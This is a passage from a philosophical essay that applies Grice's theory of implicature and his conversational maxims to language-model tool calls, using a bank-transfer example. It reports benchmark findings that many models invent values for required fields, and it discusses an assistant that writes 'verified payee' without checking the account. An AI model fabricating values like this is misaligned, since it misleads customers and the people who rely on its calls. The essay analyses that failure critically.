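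The third premise is a bigger problem. Saul describes a similar letter about Fred, a good typist and a bad philosopher. The referee mentions only his typing, expecting a philosophy committee to infer that he is bad at philosophy. Unknown to her, Fred has applied for a job as a typist. His prospective employers have exactly the information they need, so they don't have to suppose that she thinks anything more. Likewise, a call that passes the schema check gives `transfer` the amount and account it needs. The 200 looks incomplete only to a reader who compares it with the invoice and wonders about the difference.

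The fourth premise rules out the third condition for a sender who knows what a parser is, but not for every sender, because the condition concerns what the sender *thinks* the reader can do. A customer who fills in an online form, for example, may wrongly believe that a clerk will read it.

### Trying to implicate something

A reader's limits may not decide what a sender implicates. Kent Bach argues in *Saying, meaning, and implicating* that implicatures are things speakers mean, and that what a speaker means depends on her intention. The hearer's inference is only how he finds out what she meant. If someone describes dinner at an expensive restaurant by saying "It didn't make me sick", she implicates that it wasn't very good, even if her listener misses the point. Wayne Davis takes a similar view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, where he distinguishes the evidence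 people use to detect an implicature from what makes it exist.

If Bach and Davis are right, a call may implicate something even though the parser infers nothing. But Bach also holds, following Grice, that to mean something is to intend one's audience to recognise that very intention, and people can't normally intend what they believe to be impossible. A customer who knows that a parser will process her payment may send only half, but she can't intend the parser to recognise why. So on Bach's account, a sender can normally implicate something to a parser only if she is mistaken or unsure about what will read the call.

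On Davis's view, such senders can implicate something. In a case Saul takes from his 1998 book, Carl says he feels sick and Diane replies, "A flying saucer is nearby." Davis holds that Diane may well be implicating that Carl could get help from the doctors on board, although Carl sees no connection. By the same reasoning, the customer who imagines a clerk behind the online form does implicate that she is holding back half the money. Saul finds this hard to accept. Speakers can't make their words say whatever they like, and she thinks their control over what they implicate has limits too.

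Saul therefore separates conversational implicature in Grice's sense from two other things. An *utterer-implicature* is what the speaker tries to implicate, believing that Grice's conditions hold. An *audience-implicature* is what the audience takes the speaker to be implicating. A conversational implicature needn't be either. The table applies all three to the half payment.

| Situation | Utterer-implicature | Audience-implicature | Conversational implicature |
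|---|---|---|---|
| The customer thinks a clerk will read the form, but only a parser does | yes | no | no |
| A clerk has the invoice and understands | yes | yes | yes |
| A clerk has the invoice but reads too quickly to notice | yes | no | yes |
| The customer mistypes 400 as 200, and a clerk takes it as a message | no | yes | no |

The third row shows why Saul wants to keep Grice's notion. In her example, a referee writes that Wesley's main virtues as a philosopher are punctuality, attractive fonts and an encyclopaedic knowledge of illegal drugs. A hasty committee notices only "encyclopaedic knowledge", hires him and later complains. The referee can reply that she made her opinion available and that the committee should have worked it out. *Writing letters in the age of Grice* (Bianchi 2013) likewise counts a missed message as an implicature if the speaker made her intention available.

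A customer whose payment went to a parser can't give the referee's reply. If she complains that the bank should have marked the invoice as disputed, the bank can answer that a payment of 200 didn't make the dispute available to the program that received it. This answer is less convincing if the bank promised on its form that a member of staff would read every payment. The bank is then at fault for her belief that someone would read hers, though by Saul's standard she has still only tried to implicate something.

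### The programmer as the hearer

One could object to the first premise by saying that the parser isn't the reader. A programmer decided in advance how the parser would respond, so perhaps a call is a message to her, much as a letter to a company is a message to the people who run it.

This doesn't help with the roof example, because the programmer wrote `transfer` before there was an invoice and may never see the call. The clerk's argument relies on facts about this customer and this debt, and Grice requires both participants to have such facts and to know or assume that they share them.

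She could, however, have foreseen half payments in general:

```python
if amount < invoice.total:
    invoice.status = "disputed"
```

A sender who knows this rule can dispute an invoice by paying part of it, but the partial payment is a signal with a fixed effect. The program doesn't infer why a cooperative person would pay half, so it also marks the invoice as disputed when the customer is merely short of money. Grice held that an implicature is conventional, or part of the meaning of the words, if we grasp it through an intuition that no argument can replace. The rule is closer to conventional implicature, since it makes a dispute part of what a low amount does.

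The programmer can implicate things in the other direction, through the tool's description. If the programmer writes "Sends money to accounts in France and Germany", a reader may gather that the tool doesn't work for Spain. The programmer wrote the description for other developers or language models, who can make that inference.

### A model that may not know its reader

The third condition is awkward to apply when the sender is a language model, because it depends on what the sender thinks the hearer can do. A model may send calls in the same format to a parser, to a tool that runs on another language model, and to a queue that a clerk works through. The tool's description may not show which of these will receive a call, so the sender sometimes has reason to expect the hearer to draw an inference.

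If the model has no beliefs about its reader, the third condition fails for a different reason than it does for an informed human sender, who believes that the parser can't work anything out. Developers could investigate this by changing one line of the description from "processed automatically" to "read by a payments clerk" and comparing the arguments. If the model adds explanations to the memo only in the second case, its calls are at least sensitive to what the reader can do.

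Doubts about whether models have communicative intentions matter less here than one might expect because, as Saul points out, Grice's three conditions don't clearly require the speaker to mean what she implicates. In another of Saul's example letters, a referee describes in detail the courses Roland has taken, without praising him, and hopes the committee will overlook what this suggests. The letter meets all three conditions even though she wants the committee to believe the opposite. The conditions do still require her to *think* that the committee could work out what the letter implicates. If a model can't think this of a reader, it can't conversationally implicate anything to a clerk either, although the clerk may well think it does.

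### The same call to three readers

The half payment fails the second condition when a parser reads it, whatever the sender believes. A human sender can meet all three conditions if the reader is a clerk who has the invoice and the sender knows the clerk has it. A clerk who has never seen the invoice can't tell that 200 euros is half the amount due.

A language model that receives the call can produce the clerk's argument, or act as if it had. Whether it presumes anything about the sender as a clerk does is open to dispute, but the third condition requires only that the sender think it can work out or grasp the point. A sender with good evidence of that could reasonably rely on it. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) reported that the models of that time matched people on some tests of implied meaning but struggled on others, such as those involving breaches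 of social expectations. Today's models are far more capable. The paper also stressed that models lacked direct access to much of the context people use, and greater skill doesn't remove that problem. The model can connect the 200 euros with the invoice only if the application has supplied the invoice or a way to look it up.

The same call can implicate something to one reader and nothing to another, as ordinary sentences can. To a driver with an empty tank, "There is a garage round the corner" implicates that the garage has petrol, but it doesn't implicate this to a pedestrian looking for a landmark.

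### When the sender leaves something out

People often communicate by leaving things out, so omission is a good test of the difference between readers. Grice's best-known example is a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and attendance. The reader reasons that the writer knows the candidate's work and knows that the employer wants to hear about it, and concludes from the omission that the work is bad.

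Suppose a clerk asks the customer, "Should the payment go today, and should we notify Mara?" The customer replies, "Send it today, please." The clerk will probably take this as a "no" to the second question, or ask again. Now suppose a model turns the same reply into `transfer(amount=200, account="4471", send_today=True)`, and the function begins like this:

```python
def transfer(amount, account, send_today=False, notify_payee=True):
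```

The call omits `notify_payee`, so Python uses the default value, `True`, and Mara gets a message. The clerk took the same omission to mean "no". The programmer chose the default before the customer said anything, and it applies whether the model left the argument out on purpose or by mistake.

Databases often treat silence as a "no" instead. In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described the *closed-world assumption*, under which a program treats a simple fact as false if it can't derive it from the database. In symbols, for a database *DB* and a simple fact *A*:

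`if DB ⊬ A, then assume ¬A`

If 4471 isn't in the customer's list of saved payees, the program concludes that it isn't a saved payee, although this isn't recorded anywhere. Without the assumption that the list is complete, the answer would be "unknown".

People make a similar inference. Bach quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that someone who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker didn't see them all, because she would most likely have said so if she had. Mill adds that this inference works only if the speaker must have known whether the children she saw were all of them. Similarly, the closed-world assumption gives reliable answers only if the records are complete. A list of saved payees is complete almost by definition, but a list of people the customer trusts would not be. A listener can consider whether the speaker was in a position to know, but the program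 applies the assumption to either list.

The difference is clearest with alternatives. If a colleague says "Mara's account is at the Lyon branch or the Paris branch", most listeners will gather that he doesn't know which. Suppose a database contains the same statement. It entails neither that the account is in Lyon nor that it is in Paris, so the rule adds that it is in neither, and the database contradicts itself. Reiter recognised this problem and showed that it doesn't arise in a restricted kind of database, called a Horn database, which can't state alternatives like this one. Listeners avoid the contradiction by inferring why the speaker didn't name a single branch, whereas the rule doesn't depend on why a fact is missing.

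### Absent and null

A structured message can leave out a value by omitting the field or by setting it to `null`, which usually stands for "no value". Programs can treat these two as opposites, although a person might treat a blank line on a form and a line with a dash through it as much the same answer.

JSON Merge Patch, a 2014 internet standard also known as RFC 7396, is a format for changing part of a record. Suppose the customer has a standing order with an end date, and the model wants to raise the amount:

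```text
current record   {"amount": 200, "account": "4471", "end_date": "2027-06-30"}

patch 1          {"amount": 220}
result           {"amount": 220, "account": "4471", "end_date": "2027-06-30"}

patch 2          {"amount": 220, "end_date": null}
result           {"amount": 220, "account": "4471"}
```

A merge patch leaves absent fields unchanged and removes fields whose value is `null`. The second patch therefore removes the end date, and the payments may continue until someone stops them. Omitting the end date from an HTTP `PUT` request would also remove it, because `PUT` normally replaces the whole record.

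This can go wrong when a model writes the message. OpenAI's strict mode requires a call to include every declared field, but developers can make a field effectively optional by allowing `null`. A model may then write `"end_date": null` because the customer didn't mention an end date. If the application forwards this unchanged as a merge patch, the patch deletes the existing date. A clerk who read the customer's message would be unlikely to conclude that she wanted to keep paying indefinitely. The safe solution is for the application to remove such nulls before forwarding the call and provide a separate way to request a deletion.

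### Can a memo cancel a default?

Grice argued that speakers must be able to cancel a conversational implicature. "Some athletes smoke" normally implicates that not all of them do, but a speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradicting herself. The context can also cancel an implicature if it makes clear that the speaker isn't following the usual principle.

Suppose that `transfer` also has an optional `currency` parameter with the default "EUR". If the choice of euros were an implicature of leaving the parameter out, the sender should be able to cancel it in the memo:

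```python
transfer(amount=200, account="4471",
         memo="This is in dollars, not euros")
```

The program sends 200 euros and stores the memo. A clerk would have stopped, and a language model might have. The parser treats the memo as a comment and does not connect its words with the currency.

The sender can override the default and get dollars by writing `currency="USD"`, which somewhat resembles cancelling an implicature. But only a value in that field can override the default, while a speaker can cancel an implicature with any words, or even a tone of voice, that her listener understands.

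Some implicatures are hard to cancel. Marcu points out that "John bought a new car, but I don't believe it" sounds wrong, although the speaker conveys the belief without stating it. So one failed cancellation wouldn't prove that the default isn't an implicature. Still, a listener notices the clash in the sentence about John and asks what the speaker means, whereas the parser accepts the memo about dollars.

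Another of Grice's tests gives the same result. An implicature that depends on what someone says, rather than how she says it, should survive rewording. A second bank could offer `send_money(amount=200, account="4471")` with the same description but dollars as the default currency. The two calls seem to make the same request, yet one sends euros and the other sends dollars.

### Exactly 200

Numbers raise a similar problem. Someone who says "I have one child" may mean at least one or exactly one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grice and the linguist Laurence Horn held that the sentence means "at least one" and that speakers often implicate "exactly one". The linguist Robyn Carston holds that the sentence means neither and that context determines which one the speaker is saying. Davis adds that the sentence may be ambiguous.

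When a program receives `amount=200`, it runs something like `balance = balance - amount`, so exactly 200 euros leave the account. The program doesn't have to rule out 250 by reasoning that a sender who wanted 250 would have said so. In `find_accounts(min_balance=200)`, the same number means at least 200, because the code compares balances using `>=`.

The inference may have taken place earlier, when the model wrote the call. If a customer writes "Make sure Mara has 200 euros for the trip" and mentions that Mara already has 50, the model has to decide whether the customer means 200 in total or 200 more. It may decide on 200 in total and put 150 in the call. The parser then receives an exact number, with no record that the request was ambiguous.

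### Programs that do compute implicatures

Some programs reason about why a person chose one message over another. Fried and colleagues describe *reference games*, in which a speaker sees several objects, such as three colour swatches, and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. "Plain blue" may refer to a different swatch depending on what the other two look like. Researchers often model the listener with the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) framework, which calculates what an informative speaker would have said about each object.

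In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), Yewen Pu and colleagues applied this idea to programming by example, where a user gives examples of what she wants and the software finds a program that fits them. Usually many programs fit. A small invented case shows how the calculation works. A customer wants the bank to ask for her approval before some payments, and the software considers two rules:

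- Rule A: ask about every payment.
- Rule B: ask only about payments over 100 euros.

She can give one example, either a payment of 5 euros that needs approval or a payment of 150 euros that needs approval. She chooses the 150. Both rules fit, so a literal reader gives each a probability of 1/2. The pragmatic reader also considers what else she could have shown. With *r* for a rule and *e* for an example, and with both rules equally likely at the start, RSA uses three steps:

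```text
L0(r | e) ∝ 1 if r fits e, otherwise 0     (literal reader)
S1(e | r) ∝ L0(r | e)                      (informative sender)
L1(r | e) ∝ S1(e | r)                      (pragmatic reader)
```

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so each row of results must be scaled to sum to 1. If the customer wanted rule A, the 5-euro example would identify it with certainty, while the 150-euro example would leave its probability at 1/2. An informative sender therefore chooses them with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If she wanted rule B, only the 150-euro example would fit, so she would choose it every time.

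| | Rule A: every payment | Rule B: over 100 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sender shows 150 euros | 1/3 | 1 |
| Literal reader's probability after seeing 150 euros | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pragmatic reader's probability after seeing 150 euros | 1/4 | 3/4 |

This is the inference from "some" to "not all" in numerical form. The customer could have shown a small payment and didn't, so she probably doesn't want the bank to ask about small payments. The formula for the sender replaces the presumption that she is cooperating, and the calculation replaces the hearer's argument. A customer who knows the software works this way can choose the 150-euro example *because* the software will reach the intended conclusion from it, so she can meet Grice's third condition.

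Pu and colleagues built such a program for patterns on a grid, and found that people communicated with it more effectively than with a version that only checked whether a program fitted the examples. But an exact calculation must compare many possible programs and examples, which soon takes too long. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2024) had models play both sender and reader, then used informative examples from these exchanges as training data. The resulting model was better at guessing the regular expressions (patterns for matching text) that people had in mind.

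Another 2024 paper, *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, by Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, replaces most of the calculation with a list. The software works out the pragmatic answers in advance and condenses them into one ranking of all the programs. It then returns the highest-ranked program that fits the user's examples. Pu and colleagues prove that, with a single example, this method chooses the same program as the full calculation. In the customer's case, the ranking would put rule B above rule A, so the software would return rule B after the 150-euro example. After the 5-euro example it would return rule A, the only rule that fits.

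When the software uses this ranking, it reasons about the customer no more than `transfer` does when it fills in a default. She can still rely on it to reach the conclusion she intends, because the ranking stores the results of earlier reasoning about senders like her. Whether she implicates rule B or merely selects it depends on whether Grice's hearer must work out the implicature at the time. Grice says only that the hearer must be able to work it out, and software that has kept the ranking but discarded the calculation no longer can.

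## Do Grice's maxims still bind the sender?

A call to a parser carries no implicature, but its sender can still make up an account number or leave out something the customer asked for. Faults like these look like breaches of Grice's maxims. Whether they are depends on what it means for the maxims to apply to a call, and there are three possibilities:

- The descriptive claim is that senders generally follow the maxims.
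- The prescriptive claim is that senders ought to follow them.
- The generative claim is that the maxims produce implicatures, because readers presume that senders follow them.

The generative claim, that the maxims give rise to implicatures, is false of calls that only a parser reads, because parsing involves no assumptions about the sender. The descriptive claim, that senders follow the maxims, has to be tested by experiment, and experiments show that many models make things up when a form has no place for an honest answer. The prescriptive claim, that senders should follow the maxims, holds, but the sender owes this duty to the people who depend on the call, not to the parser.

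The prescriptive claim may stand without the generative one, because a norm can be reasonable even if nobody draws inferences from it. A bookkeeper, for example, should enter the right figures whether or not anyone will infer anything beyond them. One could doubt this on the basis of Kent Bach's view, which Garnock-Jones (2017) quotes in *Conversational Concurrency*, a dissertation on programming languages. Bach holds that the maxims are best understood as presumptions, which listeners rely on and speakers exploit. On that view, a maxim has little purpose when nobody presumes anything. Grice, however, hoped to show that it is reasonable for people to follow the maxims and that they should not abandon them.

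### Screws, sugar and programs

Grice also thought that the maxims have counterparts in cooperation without talk. For quantity, a helper should hand a mechanic who needs four screws four, not two or six. For quality, a helper should not give salt to a cook who asks for sugar. For relation, he should not pass her an oven cloth while she is still mixing the cake, although she may need one later. For manner, he should make clear what he is doing and not take too long over it.

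A helper who hands a mechanic two screws when she needs more has made a mistake, whether or not she wonders why he did it. A function call is similar, because its arguments are mostly things the function needs to do its job.

Garnock-Jones applies the maxims directly to concurrent programs, whose components run at the same time and exchange messages to complete a shared task. He treats these exchanges as conversations and proposes checking each message against each maxim. He uses the maxims both as advice for designing a protocol and as a guide to typical design mistakes. He mostly sets aside deliberate violations, because he assumes that the components aim to cooperate, but he thinks accidental ones matter.

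Garnock-Jones's main example is Grice's maxim against saying too much. Grice wasn't sure this maxim was needed, since extra information might only waste time. But he added that extra information could also mislead hearers, who may think it has a point. Garnock-Jones finds both problems in software. Unnecessary messages use up bandwidth, and a programmer who sees them may wrongly conclude that they serve a purpose.

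He also describes a file transfer in which the receiver acknowledges each part as it arrives, and the sending program uses these acknowledgements to record what the receiver has. If the receiver discards the data but acknowledges it anyway, the record is wrong, even though neither program has inferred what the other meant. The false acknowledgement breaks a norm of quality without any implicature.

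The dissertation shows that the maxims can be applied to messages between programs, but not that anyone needs them. Its evidence is about whether its new programming language makes concurrent programs simpler to write, not whether programmers design better protocols when they think about the maxims.

### The maxims applied to a transfer

Suppose the customer asks the assistant to send Mara 200 euros for the October rent and gives the account number. The `transfer` function has an optional `memo` argument, which the bank forwards to Mara. Every call in the table passes the schema check.

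| Maxim | A call that follows it | A call that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | `transfer(amount=200, account="4471", memo="October rent")` | The same call with `memo="October rent, as agreed by phone"`, when the model has no evidence of a phone call |
| Quantity | `transfer(amount=200, account="4471", memo="October rent")` | The same call with `memo="October rent, late because I was in hospital"`, when the customer mentioned the hospital only to the assistant |
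| Relation | `get_fee(amount=200)`, when the customer has so far only asked what a transfer would cost | `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")` at the same point in the conversation |
| Manner | `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")` | `transfer(amount=100, account="4471")` twice, which leaves Mara to work out that the two payments belong together |

The parser handles the calls in the right-hand column as smoothly as the others. The customer and Mara bear the consequences.

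The maxim of quality suits an attestation argument or a statement in a memo, but it needs some adjustment for `account="4471"`, which specifies an action. The closest norm comes from Grice's example of sugar and salt, and it is that the sender should supply the account the customer wants. The maxim's requirement for evidence also applies, although the call doesn't show whether the model guessed the number.

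A sender also has one less reason to be brief when the reader is a parser. Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, designed software that describes objects to people. If a room has only one table, "Sit by the table" is enough to identify it, and a listener who hears "Sit by the brown wooden table" may wonder why the colour and the wood matter. Dale and Reiter therefore wanted their software to avoid descriptions that lead people to false conclusions. A parser doesn't draw such conclusions from a memo that mentions a hospital. The reason to leave the hospital out is the customer's privacy, which doesn't depend on anyone's inferences.

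The schema enforces parts of the maxims. Required fields prevent the sender from giving too little information about those fields, and types rule out some kinds of obscurity. A schema can't enforce the requirement to have evidence for what one says, because a required field makes the sender supply a value even when the sender has no grounds for one.

### A required field and no evidence

Grice noticed that the maxims of quantity and quality can clash. In his example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less information than the first person wanted, but a more precise answer would have gone beyond what the speaker knew. The listener can work out that the speaker doesn't know which town the friend lives in.

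A form may leave no room for such an answer. Suppose the bank adds a required field called `relationship` to `transfer`, with the permitted values `"family"`, `"landlord"` and `"business"`. The customer writes only "Please send 200 euros to Mara, her account is 4471." The model has four main options.

| Response | Quality | Quantity | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent `"family"` | broken | satisfied only in form | The bank now has a false record, which looks like a true one |
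| Send `null`, if the schema allows it | respected | partly satisfied | The function may treat `null` as an instruction instead of as "unknown" |
| Ask the customer | respected | satisfied once she answers | It takes time, and she may be away |
| Decline to make the call | respected | broken | Mara doesn't get her money |

If the field accepted any string, the model could also write "not stated", much like the man in Grice's example who answered "Somewhere in the South of France".

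Developers' tools affect which of these options a model has. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract data from long documents, notes that a struggling model can skip a field or write `null` when the schema appears only in the prompt. Under constrained decoding, it can do so only if the schema allows it.

OpenAI warns that the output may still fail to match the schema in some cases, such as when the model refuses for safety reasons or the response reaches its length limit. It doesn't list lack of evidence as an example, so the developer has to provide a way to express it.

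### What models do when a value is missing

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) tested whether models choose the right response when a tool or a value is missing. They started with human-written requests from an existing benchmark. To remove a value, they chose one required parameter and had a language model rewrite the request without it. They also wrote requests that the available tools couldn't fulfil. The test has 3,652 questions, each with four possible responses: call the tool, ask for more information, admit being unable to answer, or answer directly, which is always wrong because every question needs a tool.

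When Ross and colleagues could read a model's internal probabilities, they counted the response with the highest probability as its choice. The eight existing models they tested this way chose correctly in 43% to 51% of cases. Closed models wrote their own replies, which another model then classified. GPT-4o scored 61% on this version, which used 300 of the questions. Several of the open models correctly asked for a missing value in more than half of the cases where one was missing, but they often chose a call with an invented value instead.

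Ross and colleagues trained two small models on examples of all the correct responses, which raised their When2Call scores from just under 50% to about 68%. But both models became worse at making calls when a call was right, and the larger one fell from 62% to 58% on a separate test of ordinary calls. When the researchers instead trained the larger model on pairs of better and worse responses, it reached 70% on When2Call and stayed at 62% on ordinary calls. So a model can learn when not to make a call without getting worse at making calls, but training it on examples of correct responses may not be enough.

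The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing among four prepared responses is different from running a live system. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) let models of the same period use working tools. They made 599 incomplete requests by manually removing essential details from complete ones. They asked each model whether it had enough information and then let it try the task. In a second experiment, the model could also ask a person questions. Another language model judged whether the final answer solved the task.

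| Model | Noticed that information was missing | Solved incomplete requests | Solved them when it could ask a person | Solved complete requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 31% | 61% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 36% | 61% | 68% |
| Llama 405B | 11% | 25% | 53% | 53% |
| Qwen 72B | 8% | 40% | 48% | 54% |

Asking restored most of the performance that the first three models had lost because of the missing details. Some results from DRIFT-BENCH are less favourable to asking, since the option to ask led certain models to fail on web services.

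GPT-4o detected missing information much less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but solved slightly more of the incomplete requests. In 33% of those requests, GPT-4o indicated that it had enough information and then produced an answer that the judge accepted, so a test that counts only solved tasks rewards guessing.

Some of these guesses were reasonable, though. When a user asked how "the stock" was doing today without naming a company, a model might assume that she meant the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Treviño and colleagues attribute such successes to ordinary pragmatics. A user who wanted a particular company would probably have named it, so the omission is some evidence of what she wants. Under the maxim of quality, the sender needs adequate evidence but not an explicit statement, and what counts as adequate depends on the stakes. An assumption about a share index does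 little harm if it is wrong. A model can't infer an account number in the same way, because there is no usual account that people mean when they don't give one.

### When the form has no room for "unknown"

More recent evidence comes from *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher. Usman gave 13 models social media posts with their like and reply counts, but not the text of the replies, and asked about the public reaction. The input and question stayed the same, but the answer format varied between prose, a form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or `null`, and a form with required fields and no such option. Any description of what people felt was an invention, since the models could not see the replies.

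| Model | Invented a reaction in prose | With an "insufficient evidence" option | With required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |

The clash is clearest in the results for GPT-5.5. It was almost always honest in prose and always honest when the form allowed it to be, but with required fields, it filled in a reaction in all 40 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an explanation in prose every time instead of filling in the form, and Opus did the same in 74% of trials. These refusals follow the maxim of quality, but a program that requires a completed form will treat them as malformed output.

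Usman got more detailed results from 20 customer support tickets whose phone calls nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 always invented an answer in the required field for the customer's mood, which had a fixed list of values, but in the free-text field for a quotation it always wrote that none was available. Opus returned a form of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, which Usman calls *structured refusal*. A developer could write code to handle such a reply more easily than a paragraph of apology. When the transcript was available, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't simply being cautious about the form.

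Adding an "insufficient evidence" option is therefore an easy improvement, but it doesn't work for every model. In a further test with five open-weight models, a grammar restricted output to the form but allowed this option. In about 200 trials, the models never used it in the three fields that described the reaction. An instruction not to infer people's feelings also failed to help four of six models when the fields were required, although Usman tried it only ten times with each model.

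These trials used forms for extracting information, not live calls that move money, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.8 is the newest model of its family. Sonnet's behaviour also varied with the subject, as it invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials but never the words of a customer. The figures therefore don't reliably predict how often a model would invent the `relationship` in a transfer. But they count against the descriptive claim, because several models gave up quality when the form made quantity compulsory.

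The developer shares the fault with the model when a function requires a value that the sender may not have and offers no way to decline, because that design creates the clash. For the transfer, the best design would permit `"unknown"` and define what the function does with it, perhaps holding the payment until the customer answers. If the bank doesn't need to know the relationship, it should drop the field.

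### Earlier attempts to write the maxims into messages

In the 1990s, researchers tried to build norms like these into the messages themselves. They were designing languages in which independent programs, called agents, could inform, ask and request. One of the best known came from FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Its definition of "inform" sets conditions on what the sender believes. For a sender *i*, a receiver *j* and a statement *p*, they come to this:

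```text
inform(i, j, p) is permitted only if
    i believes p, and
    i does not believe that j already has a view on p
intended effect: j believes p
```

Having a view on *p* includes thinking that *p* is probably true or probably false. The condition on belief resembles the maxim of quality, and the condition on the receiver's view resembles the maxim against giving more information than necessary. It would be improper for an assistant to tell a bank's agent that the customer had confirmed a payment if the assistant didn't believe this or thought the agent already knew.

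Monz (2000), in *Modeling Ambiguity in a Multi-Agent System*, went further and added the maxim of manner. In his system, a sentence may have several readings, and an agent may tell it to others only if one reading meets these conditions:

1. The sender knows that this reading is true.
2. The sender knows that it isn't yet common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.
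3. For every other reading, the sender knows that it is already common knowledge whether that reading is true or false.

Suppose the customer knows two Maras, and an agent wants to say "Mara's account is closed" about Mara Vogel. It may do so if everyone involved already knows, and knows that the others know, that Mara Stein's account is open, because the listeners can then rule out the wrong reading. If the system strictly enforces all three conditions, the intended reading always becomes common knowledge, but if it treats them only as defaults, a sender can break them and leave the listeners unsure.

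Monz could state these conditions because his model specifies exactly what every agent knows. A bank has no such information about the programs that contact it. In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected on these grounds to standards that define a proper message by the sender's beliefs. He argued that nobody outside the sender can check whether it has complied, especially when different companies have built the agents. Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. An agent that informs a bank of something would then be answerable for the truth of that statement, whatever the agent believed.

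The objection is at least as strong for language models, since people dispute whether they have beliefs at all. But the maxim of quality also requires evidence, which is easier to check than belief. Most of a model's evidence in a particular case is in the customer's messages and the results of earlier calls, and the bank can keep both. It can replace "Don't send `account_verified=true` unless you believe it" with "Don't send `account_verified=true` unless `verify_payee` has succeeded for this account". Ordinary code can enforce that rule, as the gates in the airline experiments did for other rules.

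FIPA's language and a similar one called KQML never became the standard way for software to communicate. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) attributes this to their dependence on hand-built vocabularies, which were hard to maintain and too rigid for open-ended use. It also surveys 18 newer agent protocols and finds that most deliver messages and check their form well, but provide little for clarifying a request or verifying what it means. Developers handle those tasks in prompts and in the code around the model. These systems still have norms about evidence and relevance, but mostly as instructions to the model and no longer as part of the definition of a message.

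### Whether ordinary rules already cover this

Programmers wrote correct calls long before anyone suggested applying Grice's maxims to them. In the approach that Bertrand Meyer named *design by contract*, a caller must make sure that a function's preconditions hold before calling it. That requirement, together with a rule that the arguments should match what the customer asked for, is enough to show that most of the faulty calls in the table are wrong, without using the maxims.

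A call can satisfy both the function's contract and the customer's request and still break Grice's maxim against saying things without adequate evidence. The clearest case is a lucky guess, where the only fault is that the model had no good reason to send the call. The contract doesn't rule this out because it covers conditions when the function runs, not how the model arrived at the call.

A developer can also write that demand down as a rule. SOPBench does so by requiring certain checks before each action, and the maxim adds nothing to such a rule. The objection is therefore largely right about a system whose rules are complete, but few systems have complete rules. The maxims are useful for finding what the rules leave out, such as what to do when a required value is unknown, or whether a memo may repeat what the customer said in confidence. Garnock-Jones uses them in much this way.

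The maxims are less useful for deciding what the missing rule should be. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers them as norms for conversational systems and concludes that they are a promising guide but not sufficient alone, because what satisfies them varies with the context. For example, the maxims identify the clash between an empty `relationship` field and an invented value, but they don't settle whether the model should ask, send `null` or decline. That depends on what the bank does with the answer and how urgently Mara needs the money.

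### Cooperating with something that has no purposes

Grice's maxims fall under a more general principle that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires. A parser doesn't accept purposes, so it seems as odd to say that a sender cooperates with it as to say that someone cooperates with a light switch.

Traum's *Speech Acts for Dialogue Agents* describes early AI work in which Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault modelled a request as a step in a plan. A speaker who wants John to do something makes the request so that he will realise she wants it, and she relies on him being cooperative enough to want it too. John then acts because he now wants to. `transfer` runs without the program adopting the customer's goal.

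Garnock-Jones answers that the purpose is the task the components share, and that a cooperative component "wishes" (his quotation marks) for the whole group to succeed. The wish is a figure of speech. A simpler account is that the purposes belong to the people who use and run the system. Suppose the mechanic has a machine that takes screws from a tray, and her helper puts in two instead of four. He has let down the mechanic, not the machine. Similarly, a model that sends the wrong amount fails the customer, and perhaps the bank.

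This account also explains why the same call can be wrong in one setting and harmless in another. A tester who sends an invented account number to a copy of the system with no real money breaks no norm, because nobody wants that payment to be correct. With a real customer, the same number is a serious fault. The parser is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the people involved.

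If the sender owes the duty to the customer and the bank, the maxims don't govern the exchange between sender and parser, and that exchange isn't a conversation. A critic could say that this gives up the original claim. But the prescriptive claim requires only that the sender have reason to give accurate, sufficient and relevant arguments, and the people involved supply that reason even though the parser isn't a partner in conversation. The norm that still applies is the kind Grice illustrated with screws and sugar, which covers joint work in general.

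It is less clear whether a language model can owe anyone a duty. If it can't, its developers and operators have a duty to build and run the system so that its calls meet the same standards, and they are to blame for bad calls.

Basing the duty on people also makes their disagreements relevant. The bank may want the `relationship` field completed because it sells the statistics, while the customer would rather not say who Mara is. The maxim of quality still counts against inventing an answer. But how much information the call should contain depends on whose purpose the exchange serves, and Grice's principle assumes that the participants have already accepted a purpose.

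## Who can be misled by a call that only a program was meant to read?

Suppose the assistant sends `transfer(amount=200, account="4471", memo="verified payee")` without looking up the account. The memo is false, but the program only stores it, so it has no effect on the payment.

An argument can mislead the parser only if it affects what the program does, and even then only in a limited sense that doesn't involve beliefs. The memo doesn't affect what the program does, so it can't mislead the parser, but it can mislead people and language models that read the call, and some of them have good reason to trust it.

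### Can a program be misled?

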